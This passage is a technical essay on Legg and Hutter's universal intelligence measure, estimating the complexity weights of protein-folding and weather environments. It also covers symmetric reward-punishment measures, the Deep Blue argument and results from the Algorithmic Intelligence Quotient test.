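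The map is harder to avoid, because mountains and coastlines come from a geological history that, like evolution, no short program is known to reproduce. About 29% of the surface is land, so on the 31 km grid the land heights alone would take about 1.5 million bits at 10 bits each. A much coarser map that only marks each 500 km square as land or sea would take about 2,000 bits. An all-ocean planet needs no map, and it would still have storms and fronts. But AIFS learned from Earth's weather, and its forecasts would probably be worse the further the simulated planet departed from Earth. Here too, the shortest environments in the domain are not the ones that suit the specialist best.

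Suppose the equations and the scoring rule take 1,000 characters of code, or 8,000 bits. The coarse map brings the total to 10,000 bits. These figures are assumptions, but it's hard to see how the true total could be close to 100 bits.

### From lengths to weights

Each bit halves an environment's weight, so these lengths lead to extremely small numbers.

| Assumed length in bits | What might have this length | Weight |
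|---|---|---|
| 20 | A very simple game | 10^(−6) |
| 300 | A folding environment, on an extremely optimistic estimate | 5 × 10^(−91) |
| 1,000 | A folding environment, on an optimistic estimate | 10^(−301) |
| 10,000 | Weather with a coarse map | 10^(−3,010) |
| 16,000 | All known physics, on Hutter's lower guess | 10^(−4,816) |
| 160,000 | All known physics, on Hutter's higher guess | 10^(−48,165) |
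| 1.2 billion | A list of the protein structures in the Protein Data Bank | 10^(−360 million) |

Because rewards are capped, a perfect protein model gains at most 5 × 10^(−91) from a 300-bit folding environment. An agent that earns 0.01 more in a single 20-bit game gains about 10^(−8), which is 2 × 10^82 times as much. The game would still count for far more if the folding environment's true length were 160,000 bits.

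The measure assigns a weight to each environment, but a domain such as protein folding is a family of environments. These can differ in their protein sequences, answer format, required accuracy and distribution of rewards. The family's weight is the sum of its members' weights, so it is at least the weight of the simplest member.

The simplest protein-folding environment may be almost trivial. A chain of fifty alanines tends to coil into a regular helix, in which each amino acid is turned 100 degrees from the last and sits 1.5 ångströms further along. An 83-character Python program, or 664 bits at eight bits per character, can print the positions of fifty atoms, one per amino acid, without physics or a stored list. An environment that rewards these coordinates is a protein-folding task if the domain is defined loosely, but a model that does well in it has shown hardly any skill at folding.

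Having many variants of an environment adds little weight, because each variant needs extra bits to specify how it differs from the others. Suppose a 1,000-bit core program can be combined with any of 1,024 output formats, and naming the format takes 10 bits. Each variant then has a weight of 2^(−1,010), and all 1,024 together weigh 2^(−1,000), the same as the core program alone. More generally, if one short program can extract the shared core from every member of a family, the family's total weight is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the core's complexity in bits. For 1,000-bit environments to match the weight of one 20-bit game, there would have to be 2^980 of them, or about one in a million of all 1,000-bit strings.

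### Why nobody can prove that the weight is small

Every length in the table comes from describing a program, so it is only an upper bound on K, and the weight beside it is a lower bound. Showing that the weight is small requires an upper bound on the weight, which means proving that no shorter program exists.

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for every sound system of mathematical axioms and rules, there is a constant beyond which the system cannot prove lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, K. The system cannot prove that any particular object's K is above this constant, which depends on the system and the reference machine.

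Suppose a program searches all possible proofs in order for one showing that some object has a K above 10,000, then prints the first such object it finds. The search code might take 5,000 bits, and the number 10,000 takes fewer than 30 more. If such a proof existed, this program of about 5,030 bits would print an object proved to need more than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, even though almost all objects have a K above 10,000. The same argument rules out proofs for any threshold well above the length of the search program.

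The theorem allows proofs about small values of K. Proving that a folding environment needs more than 300 bits might be possible in principle, but it would require ruling out about 2^300 shorter programs, many of which run forever without any sign that they will.

Very weak upper bounds on protein folding's weight are easier to prove. All the weights add up to at most 1, so if researchers found unrelated environments whose weights totaled 0.9, protein folding could have at most 0.1. Proving a bound of 10^(−90) this way would require accounting for all but 10^(−90) of the total, which would again mean determining what a vast number of programs do.

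Counting environments doesn't prove that the weight is tiny either. Fewer than 2^300 environments can have a K below 300, so almost all environments are more complex than that, but protein folding is not a random choice from the list. It follows from physical laws that are surprisingly short to write down. The evidence for a tiny weight is that no short program is known and that every known design needs a lot of detail, such as the amino acids, the constants and the map. This is good evidence but not a proof, so the claim that W is close to zero is an estimate, even though the limit that W sets on the score is a theorem.

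### The bias towards simple environments

Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A protein environment is above 100 bits on all of the estimates, so it has almost no effect on the score.

He gives no calculation for this, and the exact share depends on the reference machine, but a simple model supports his claim. Suppose that each program starts with a code for the number of free bits that follow. A standard code for the number n takes about 2 × log₂(n) + 1 bits. Each program with n free bits has very little weight, but there are 2^n of them, so together they have about 1/(2n²). If every program defines a different environment, programs longer than 100 bits have about 1.3% of the total weight, and those longer than 1,000 bits have about 0.1%. But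 that 1.3% is spread over more than 2^100 environments, and a specialist does well in very few of them.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) also object that the measure gives too much weight to simple environments. An agent that excelled at complex tasks but was bad at simple ones would score badly. They suppose that about 16 environments have a complexity of 4 bits or less, and say that these would have about 95% of the weight. The number is only an illustration, because no environment would have a program that short on a realistic reference machine. They also point out that many of the simplest environments don't distinguish between agents, because they always send the same reward. And they doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

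They also partly defend the emphasis on simple tasks, because complex environments often contain simple ones. For example, the agent's first action may decide which of two independent smaller environments it will face. The complexity of the whole is roughly the sum of the two, but the agent only ever meets one. Competence at simple tasks therefore carries over to many complex environments. This helps a general learner much more than a specialist, since being able to fold proteins is no use in an environment that is complex for some other reason.

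One response, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe attribute to Bill Hibbard, is to include only environments above some minimum complexity L. They object that it isn't clear how to choose L, and that a test without easy tasks can't measure weak agents. The change would also do little for a protein model's score. Suppose a folding environment takes 300 bits and L is 299, so every simpler environment is excluded. In the simple model above, environments of 300 bits or more have about 0.4% of the total weight. Rescaling their weights to add up to 1 multiplies each one by about 270, which raises the folding environment from 5 × 10^(−91) to about 10^(−88). It is now among the simplest environments left, but most of the weight is spread over a huge number of others.

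Alexander's proposal removes the weights. He compares two agents by having each environment vote for the one that earns more in it, regardless of the margin. He mentions protein folding as one task an environment could set, and that environment's vote would count as much as a simple game's. Because there are infinitely many environments, he uses a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter to decide which sets of environments are large enough to win.

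Under such a rule, no finite set of environments can decide the result, so a few protein tasks don't affect it here either. An infinite family of protein tasks may or may not decide it, depending on which ultrafilter one chooses. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give an explicit example of one, so the comparison can't be carried out in practice. Alexander says his comparators are purely theoretical. He regards their dependence on the choice of ultrafilter as an advantage, because different choices might capture different kinds of intelligence.

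### Charging for running time

The physics route is short only because K ignores running time, so it's natural to ask what happens if time has a price. The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a complexity measure, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value, over all programs that produce x, of (length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps)

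Doubling a program's running time adds as much to its complexity as making the program one bit longer, so running for 10^30 steps adds about 100 bits.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt this to environments, which never finish and so have no total running time. Their version, Kt^max, adds the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond in any of the first n cycles, where n is fixed. They use it instead of K because K can't be computed, and because an environment that takes years to respond would make a test impossible to carry out. Without the limit on cycles, the program for a folding environment could send blanks for 10^30 cycles while doing one step of the simulation in each, and the time would add almost nothing to its complexity.

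The bits added for running time rule out the exact quantum simulation. Its 10^60,000 or more steps add at least 200,000 bits, which is more than Hutter's higher guess for the length of the physics program. A classical simulation, which treats atoms as balls that push and pull on each other, adds far fewer. Simulating a protein and its surrounding water, 50,000 atoms in all, for a millisecond takes 5 × 10^11 steps of two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the program computes the force between every pair of atoms at each step, it needs about 6 × 10^20 calculations, which add about 69 bits. The program gets longer, however, because it has to include the strengths of the forces between different kinds of atoms, which the quantum version calculates.

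When complexity counts running time as well as program length, the simplest design is an approximation rather than the exact one. The approximation uses a longer program to run faster, as working simulations do. A stored list takes very little time to run, but its length still rules it out for large numbers of proteins.

Replacing K with Kt does not help a protein-folding specialist, because Kt adds a term for running time and so is never smaller than K. A folding environment that takes 1,000 bits and 10^30 steps falls from a weight of 10^(−301) to about 10^(−331). Simple games lose much less weight because they run quickly. The test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose draws a finite sample of environments, using the weights as probabilities, and averages the agent's score over that sample. If a folding environment had a complexity of 300 bits, including the time term, its chance of appearing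 in a sample of a million environments would be about 5 × 10^(−85).

The charge for running time removes the obstacle to proving a ceiling on an environment's weight, at least in principle. To test whether an environment's complexity is above 60 bits, one could run every program of up to 60 bits for as long as its length allows. A 50-bit program would get 2^10 steps for each response. Any program that failed to give the right reward for one known protein in that time would be ruled out. If every program failed, the environment's weight would be below 2^(−60), or about 10^(−18). The whole search would take about 60 × 2^60, or 7 × 10^19, steps per response, which is within reach of large computers. Each further bit about doubles the work, so this method could not reach 300 bits in practice.

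## Why a model that ignores rewards can score exactly zero

The claim that a protein model gains almost nothing from its domain depends on an estimate of the domain weight W, and nobody can prove that W is small. No estimate is needed in a version of the measure where rewards can be negative as well as positive and the reference machine treats both signs alike. In that version, a protein model with a constant or random fallback scores exactly zero.

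In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) asked whether an agent's intelligence can be negative. They widened the set of environments by allowing rewards from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, with negative rewards serving as punishments. An agent that collects more punishment than reward has a negative total, and they argued that a performance measure should give it a negative score.

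Negative rewards can also leave an environment with no final total. If an environment gives rewards of 1, then −1, then 1 again forever, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Alexander and Hutter exclude such environments and keep only the computable ones in which every agent has an expected total between −1 and 1.

### Reversing the rewards

The dual of an environment is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. Where the original pays 0.3, the dual charges 0.3. The dual of an agent acts as the agent would if it confused rewards with punishments. To write this formally, let h′ be the history h with the signs of all its rewards reversed. The dual agent π′ and the dual environment μ′ are then:

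π′(a | h) = π(a | h′)

μ′(o, r | h) = μ(o, −r | h′)

The first line means that π′ responds to h as π would respond to h′. The second means that μ′ sends observation o with reward r whenever μ, given the reversed history, would send o with reward −r.

Reversing the sign of every reward turns rewards into punishments and keeps every total between −1 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward would also produce punishments, but the total could then fall without limit. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and 0 afterwards would instead give 0 in the first cycle and −1 in every later one.

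In the earlier game that rewards only up, choosing up gives a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on. In the game's dual, choosing up gives −1/2, then −1/4 and so on. Choosing down gives zero in both games. A cautious agent chooses up until its first negative reward, then always chooses down. The agent's dual chooses up until its first positive reward, then always chooses down.

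| Agent | Game | Dual game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random actions | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Cautious agent | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dual of the cautious agent | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |

The agents in the first two rows ignore their rewards, so they lose in one game exactly what they win in the other. The cautious agent loses 1/2 in the dual game before it learns that up loses reward, and then it stops losing. Its dual stops taking an action that wins and keeps taking one that loses.

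Alexander and Hutter prove the general rule behind the table:

V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ)

Replacing the agent π and the environment μ with their sign-swapped versions, π′ and μ′, reverses the sign of every reward and leaves the rest of the interaction unchanged. A history h is therefore as likely under π and μ as its sign-swapped version h′ is under π′ and μ′, so the two expected total rewards differ only in sign.

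### Making a reference machine symmetric

Gains and losses cancel in the overall score only if an environment μ and its dual μ′ have the same weight. A reference machine is symmetric if K(μ) = K(μ′) for every computable environment μ. Most machines are not symmetric, because the program for a dual may need a few extra bits to reverse the signs of the rewards.

Any machine can become symmetric with one extra keyword. Alexander and Hutter require every program on the new machine to begin with POS or NEG, which takes one bit. After POS, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. After NEG, it reverses the signs in the history, gives that history to the rest of the program, and reverses the sign of the reward that comes out. Swapping the keyword therefore turns any program for μ into an equally long program for μ′. (The machine must be able to tell where the history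 starts in its input, which is easy to arrange, for example with brackets.)

This changes complexities very little. On the new machine, an environment and its dual both have a complexity one bit more than the smaller of their two complexities on the old machine. If a folding environment took 300 bits and its dual took 310, both now take 301. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already used an opening bit of this kind in a practical test so that random agents would score zero.

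### The proof

An agent ignores rewards if its choice of action never depends on the rewards in its history. Reversing their signs then makes no difference to the agent, so it is its own dual, and π′ = π. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Because π′ = π, the general rule becomes V(π, μ′) = −V(π, μ).
2. On a symmetric machine μ and μ′ have the same weight, so 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) + 2^(−K(μ′)) V(π, μ′) = 0.
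3. The dual of every environment in the sum is also in the sum, so all the terms cancel and Υ(π) = 0.

An environment can be its own dual, for example if its reward is always zero. Step 1 then gives V(π, μ) = −V(π, μ), so V(π, μ) is zero. Rearranging the terms can change the value of some infinite sums, but not this one, because the weights add up to at most 1 and every V(π, μ) is between −1 and 1.

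### The protein model's score

A trained protein model with a constant fallback ignores rewards, because its parameters are fixed and its wrapper outputs the same coordinates for a sequence whatever reward the previous prediction received. In the single-protein environment described earlier, a model that scores 90 gets a reward of 0.9. The dual environment sends the same protein and gives a reward of −0.9 for the same coordinates. The two environments have the same weight, so their contributions to the model's score cancel. The rewards of a poor model that scored 20 would also cancel, at 0.2 and −0.2. The best protein model therefore gets the same score as an agent that repeats one action forever.

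Under the original measure, accuracy in a folding environment could raise the score by up to W. On a symmetric machine it adds nothing, however short the environment's program is. The rewards a constant agent gets from environments that reward every action also cancel out, because an environment that gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does has a dual that always gives −1.

A weather model whose forecasts don't depend on rewards also scores zero, even if it keeps learning. Suppose an engineer retrains the model every day on the latest analysis. The analyses are observations, not rewards, so the forecasts can improve every year while the score stays at zero.

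Genewein and colleagues say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure, not with the trained model. (A trained model would have to be compared with an AIXI that had received the same data.) But on a symmetric machine, a protein model's training procedure may not score higher than the trained model. If the procedure learns only from known structures that arrive as observations, it ignores rewards too.

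### A wrapper that reacts to punishment

A programmer could add a rule to the wrapper so that it sends only blanks after the first negative reward. The agent would then respond to rewards, so the theorem would no longer apply. In the environment that sets an endless series of proteins, with the reward halving from one protein to the next, a model might score 90 on each.

| Environment | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | Protein 3 | All later proteins | Total |
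|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for accuracy | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.9 |
| Dual, charges for accuracy | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.225 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |

The wrapper receives no reward until it has predicted the first protein, so that protein's contributions still cancel and all of the gain comes from later proteins. If this environment and its dual each took 300 bits to describe, together they would add 0.45 × 2^(−300), or about 2 × 10^(−91), to the score.

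The fallback alone ignores rewards and scores zero. The wrapped specialist differs from it only in the environments that count towards the domain weight W. In each of these, the two total rewards can differ by at most 2, since both lie between −1 and 1. The specialist's score therefore lies between −2W and 2W.

The score could even be negative. An environment might give a reward of −0.1 for the first structure and positive rewards for all later ones, and the new rule would then make the wrapper stop after the first.

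Alexander and Hutter's theorem does not show that any particular learner scores above zero either. Suppose that choosing up gives a reward of −1/4 in the first cycle and 1/2 in the second, and that all other rewards are zero. The cautious agent from the earlier table gets −1/4, switches to down and ends with −1/4. In the dual game, it gets 1/4, stays with up and gets −1/2, so its total is again −1/4. If the weights are equal, this game and its dual lower the agent's score by as much as the earlier pair raised it. Its overall score depends on which sort of game has more weight. An agent can also respond to rewards and still score exactly zero, if it responds to their size but not their sign.

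### A frozen language model that reads its rewards

A language model's parameters are normally frozen too, but its input, called the context, can include the rewards for its earlier attempts. Its next action can then depend on those rewards, so the theorem does not apply. Without the rewards in its context, the same model would ignore rewards and score exactly zero.

Researchers disagree about how much such models use the rewards. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a frozen model a task, added its answer and a numerical reward to the context, and asked it to try again. The answers improved as the context grew, on tasks including arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. Performance dropped when they left out the rewards, and they conclude that the models do reinforcement learning in context.

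In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with false rewards. In one version, they flipped the rewards so that the best attempts had the lowest ones. This should make a model that learns from rewards perform worse, but performance was nearly as good as with true rewards and clearly better than without past attempts in context. Using random rewards or none also made little difference.

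In a second experiment, six models received a fixed set of past attempts for each programming problem, and only the rewards changed. In 213 of the 360 model-problem pairs, the model did no better than with an empty context. In another 133, the past attempts helped, but true rewards did no better than flipped or random ones. True rewards did better than both in the remaining 14.

In a test of one model, the rewards did have a small effect in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. The model reproduced its best earlier program in 3.0% of samples when the true rewards were in the context and in 1.8% when there were none. For its worst program, the true rewards lowered the rate from 3.1% to 2.5%.

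Showing a model flipped rewards is close to running its dual on the same task. If the model does equally well either way, then by the general rule its gain on the task and its loss on the dual task nearly cancel. On this evidence, these tasks would add little to such models' scores on a symmetric measure. However, Kwon and colleagues flipped the rewards within their usual range instead of making them negative, and they used small and mid-range models. Larger models might respond more strongly to flipped rewards.

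### Is zero the right score?

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the goal. A protein model arguably has a goal of its own, to predict structures accurately, but this goal is fixed, and while some environments reward it, others reward the opposite. The model's knowledge would help an agent that could find out which kind of environment it was in, but the model alone cannot do this. It can therefore score zero and still be highly competent at its fixed goal.

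Real tasks rarely punish accuracy. No laboratory pays for wrong protein structures, yet a symmetric reference machine gives equal weight to a task that rewards correct structures and one that punishes them. Legg and Veness discuss a reference machine that closely resembles the real world, so that the chance of meeting a challenge matches its real likelihood. On such a machine, accurate structures would presumably be rewarded more often than punished, and a protein model could score above zero. That score would depend on the designer's assumption that accuracy is rewarded. The assumption is sensible for someone choosing a tool, and CASP already makes it, but it is harder to justify in a measure meant to test whether an agent can find out what is rewarded.

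Alexander and Hutter call a symmetric machine a natural and reasonable choice, but not a required one. They show that without symmetry, if the shortest program belongs to an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1, that environment can outweigh all the others and make every agent's score positive. They favor symmetry because using positive numbers for rewards is only a convention, and they think a program should have to specify which convention it follows.

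Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) give a further reason in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*. They prove that weak and strong symmetry are equivalent for any measure that is a weighted sum of expected totals. A measure is weakly symmetric if every agent that is its own dual scores zero, and strongly symmetric if every agent's score is the negative of its dual's, so that Υ(π′) = −Υ(π).

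The proof uses an agent that tosses a coin before the first cycle, then follows π throughout if it lands heads or π′ if it lands tails. Reversing the signs of the rewards only swaps the two halves, so this mixture is its own dual and scores zero under weak symmetry. Its score is also the average of Υ(π) and Υ(π′), so Υ(π′) must equal −Υ(π). Because a policy has no private memory in which to store the result of the toss, Alexander and colleagues have the mixture calculate from its own past actions how likely it is to be following π or π′, and weight the two policies' probabilities for the next action accordingly.

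Anyone who thinks an agent indifferent to the sign of its rewards should score zero must therefore accept the full symmetry. There are still many symmetric machines to choose from, and they can differ in how they rank agents that do respond to rewards.

Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value, |Υ|, as an equally valid measure. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test must know as much as someone who gets every answer right, and may have meant to answer wrongly. Similarly, an agent with a strongly negative score consistently finds the punishments, and anyone who knew this could make it useful by reversing its rewards. But nobody has found a symmetric machine on which a program can always work out whether an agent's score is positive or negative, and on some symmetric machines no such program can exist. The protein model would still score zero under |Υ|,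 because its gains and losses cancel before the absolute value is taken.

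## Whether a weak general learner outscores the specialist

On a symmetric measure, a protein model that ignores rewards scores zero, so any learner with a positive score beats it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the original measure, where the case for the learner goes back to an argument about chess in Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper.

### The Deep Blue argument

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner. The learner keeps a table of every observation it has seen and every action it has tried in response, with statistics on the rewards that followed. When an observation comes up again, the learner picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. It looks no further ahead than the next reward. Legg and Hutter conclude that this learner has a higher Υ than Deep Blue, for three reasons:

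- Chess is complex, so the chess environment has little weight.
- Deep Blue earns little in every other environment, because it only plays chess.
- The learner can use simple regularities, and almost every environment has some.

Legg and Hutter argue informally, without numbers or a proof, and say it is usually hard to establish in theory which of two more complex agents scores higher.

The weight of chess is an estimate, like the weights for proteins and weather. A chess environment needs the rules, an opponent and a reward for winning. The opponent's program can be very short because K ignores running time. A program that searches every continuation to the end of the game plays perfectly and needs only a few lines more than the rules. If the whole environment takes 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, its weight is about 10^(−2,408). Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue's expected reward in chess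 is very high, but that depends on the opponent. Deep Blue might never beat a perfect player, but it would win nearly every game against one that picks legal moves at random. This doesn't affect the argument, because rewards are capped and even a perfect record could add no more than the environment's weight.

How badly Deep Blue does outside chess depends on its fallback policy. Even with a constant or random policy, its score may not be low in absolute terms, because some environments reward any agent. But the argument requires only that the learner score higher.

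There is some evidence that specialists do badly even on tasks close to their own domain. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that agents fail at simplified versions of video games, which can be unfamiliar to the agents despite being easier. For example, the agents have trouble crossing a road with no cars on it, or catching the ball in Pong when the opposing paddle is easier to beat.

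### Does the learner really exploit simple regularities?

Legg and Hutter say that the table learner gets more reward than a random agent in "almost all" environments. Some of the small games already described can test this claim. Two of them reward a fixed action, up or down, with 1/2 for the first cycle, 1/4 for the second and so on. The other two reward alternating or repeating actions, with at most 1/4 in total. Suppose the learner gives an untried action an estimate of zero and breaks ties with a coin toss.

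In the game that pays for up, the learner has an even chance of choosing up in the first cycle. If it does, it earns 1/2. From then on it chooses up 95% of the time, because half of its random actions are also up, and so earns 95% of the remaining 1/2, or 0.475. If it starts with down, it learns only that down paid zero, so the two actions are still tied and half the reward is gone. Its expected total v therefore satisfies v = 0.5 × 0.975 + 0.5 × v/2, which gives v = 0.65.

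The learner does worse in the alternating game. When it alternates and receives a reward, it credits the reward to its latest action and repeats that action, which earns nothing. It gets about 0.09, less than the 1/8 that an agent that chooses by coin toss gets.

| Agent | Pays for up | Pays for down | Pays for alternating | Pays for repeating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
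| Random actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Table learner | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.55 |

Over the four games, the learner beats both fallbacks by an average of 0.075 per game. All of this gain comes from the two games with a fixed best action. In the other two it gains nothing on average, and a coin-tosser beats it in one of them. The learner is therefore ahead on average across these environments, but not in nearly every one.

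Legg and Hutter use the alternating game to show the learner's limits, and they also describe a playground slide. An agent at the bottom in cycle k can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. An agent at the top in cycle k slides down whatever it does and earns 2^(−k). Always resting earns 1/16 in total, climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3, and choosing by coin toss earns 0.225 on average. According to Legg and Hutter, a short-sighted learner mostly rests. If so, it does worse than the coin-tosser here too.

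Legg and Hutter respond with a series of better learners. One keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards, which lets it find the alternating pattern. Another also plans two rewards ahead, which lets it solve the slide environment. They expect each learner to score higher than the one before, since each generalises its predecessor. But this too is an informal argument. A learner with a longer memory has more table entries to fill, so it needs more experience before its statistics are useful. In environments that give most of their reward early, that delay lowers its score.

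### How large the lead has to be

The fallback decomposition turns the argument into an inequality. Let L be the learner, S the wrapped specialist and F the specialist's fallback policy, and let G be the learner's lead over the fallback, Υ(L) − Υ(F). The specialist's score is at most W above the fallback's, so

Υ(L) − Υ(S) ≥ G − W

The general learner outscores the specialist whenever G is larger than the domain weight W. This is a theorem that holds for any two policies, but the values of G and W are assumed.

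Suppose the learner earns 0.25 more than the fallback in environments with a total weight of 2^(−10), and its gains and losses in all other environments cancel. Then G is 0.25 × 2^(−10) = 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. To outscore the learner, the specialist needs a domain weight above 2^(−12), and it may need more. For example, if it earned 0.9 more than its fallback in half of its domain by weight and nothing extra in the other half, it would need a domain weight of more than 0.00054.

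A single environment with a weight of 2^(−12) has a 12-bit program, shorter than two characters of ordinary code. The very optimistic estimate for a protein-folding environment was 300 bits. If the domain weight is 2^(−300), the learner's lead is 2^288 (about 5 × 10^86) times the most the specialist could gain. Using the average gain of 0.075 from the four games instead of 0.25 would reduce the lead to about 0.00007, and the learner would still outscore the specialist.

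With W at 2^(−300), a net gain of 10^(−84) in a single 20-bit game would be enough for the learner to win, so the sign of G matters far more than its size. If the learner did slightly worse than the fallback overall, the specialist would win, and so would a useless protein model in the same wrapper.

G could be negative for a badly designed learner. The table learner spends a tenth of its actions on exploration, and it has no time to make up the lost reward in an environment that gives most of its reward in the first few cycles. It also scores lower than a constant fallback in every environment where the constant action is the best one. The four games suggest that gains elsewhere outweigh these losses, but the sample is tiny, and the result would be different if the alternating game and others like it had most of the weight.

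### A specialist with a learner as its fallback

The inequality compares the learner with a specialist that has a particular fallback. An engineer who wanted a better score could use the learner as the fallback instead. Suppose the protein model earns 0.9 more than either fallback in a 300-bit folding environment, and its recognition rule never fires anywhere else.

| System | Score above that of the constant fallback |
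|---|---|
| Protein model, constant fallback | 0.9 × 2^(−300) |
| Table learner alone | 2^(−12) |
| Protein model, table learner as fallback | 2^(−12) + 0.9 × 2^(−300) |

The combined system outscores both of the others, though its lead over the learner is minute. The same protein network is in both the top-scoring and the bottom-scoring system, so the ranking applies to whole systems, not to the network itself. Likewise, Deep Blue with a table learner added would outscore the table learner alone, provided that the chess program did more good than harm in the environments that triggered it.

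That condition can fail, because the model may start writing coordinates in environments that have nothing to do with proteins. A better design would let the learner decide when to run the model. It could treat "run the protein model" as one more entry in its table and keep statistics on the rewards that follow. After a few wasted attempts, it would stop using the model where accurate structures earn nothing or lose reward. This system is no longer a specialist, since it has designed behaviour in every environment, but it shows that one system can combine a specialist's knowledge with a learner's flexibility, and that the low score applies to a system that has the knowledge alone.

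### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test

An experiment can test, at least for one reference machine, whether a simple learner beats a fixed policy on average. Legg and Veness ran such an experiment in 2011 with a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

The test draws environments at random instead of computing each environment's K. The reference machine is BF, a programming language by Urban Müller with eight instructions. They move a pointer left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read a symbol, write a symbol, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol, so that some environments would involve chance. They treat every sequence of instructions as a valid program, so a program is easy to generate symbol by symbol until an end marker comes up.

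An agent's estimated score is its average reward over the N programs in the sample:

Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here V̂(π, pᵢ) is the total reward that the agent collects in one trial with program pᵢ. The formula has no separate factor for simplicity because short programs are sampled more often, which already gives simpler environments more weight. Every program that computes an environment adds to its weight, and the shortest adds the most.

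In each cycle, the environment's program reads the agent's latest actions from an input tape and writes a reward and then an observation. The test rescales the reward to between −100 and 100. It does not impose the cap on total reward, because nobody can tell from a program whether its total reward will stay under a cap. Instead, each trial runs for a fixed number of cycles, and early and late rewards count equally.

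Some programs never stop, and no procedure can always identify them. Legg and Veness therefore gave each program 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any that exceeded that limit. About 90% of programs stayed within it. Legg and Veness also removed pointless code, such as an addition immediately followed by a subtraction, and dropped programs that lacked instructions to read or write.

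The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is flipped, which makes the test symmetric. Legg and Veness ran each program once with each value of the bit, which made the estimates less noisy.

They tested six agents with 10,000 samples each, apart from the most expensive one, MC-AIXI, which had fewer. In trials of 100,000 cycles the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

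| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability (score: 0) |
| Freq | Uses the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations, and sometimes tries a random one |
| Q(0) | Q-learning: keeps a table of the long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
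| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but sets its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a predictive model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures; an approximation of AIXI |

Legg and Veness show the scores in a graph and give no figures in the text except Random's zero, but the order of the scores bears on the Deep Blue argument. Freq is cruder than the table learner because it ignores its observations, yet it still beat the random agent. A protein model with a constant or random fallback would have an expected score of zero in this test, since its actions would not depend on rewards. So on this reference machine, even a very weak learner like Freq outscores such a specialist. Freq's positive score was measured in the experiment. No specialist took the test, so the specialist's zero comes from the theorem about reward-ignoring agents.

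The learners' lead depends on how long they have to learn. All the scores fell in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI lost its place at the top because its complex model of the world is slow to train. The order of the others stayed the same. Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the step limit, but none of these changed the results in any important way. More search effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, while modeling a longer history seemed to stop helping after a depth of eight, although the error bars left some doubt.

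### Later runs of the test

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the AIQ experiments. His results for Freq and the three versions of Q-learning agreed well with the originals, but his values for MC-AIXI differed. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions had some effect. Vadinský judged the test to be reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between agents were small, and he suggested that the environments might not be complex enough.

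Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which train a neural network to choose actions. With enough training time, both reached about the same maximum score as classical Q-learning. With little training, the gaps were large. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network.

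Q-learning dates from 1989, and its classical form is little more than a table, yet it can match neural networks on this test. The likelier explanation is that very short random programs leave little for a more powerful method to find, though it might instead mean that the networks are no more generally intelligent. In the sample that Legg and Veness examined, almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and they found that programs of fewer than five symbols do not make very interesting environments. A test like this can separate a learner from a policy that does not learn, but it is much worse at separating competent learners from one another, a comparison that does not involve the specialist.

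### A hard-wired agent against Q-learning

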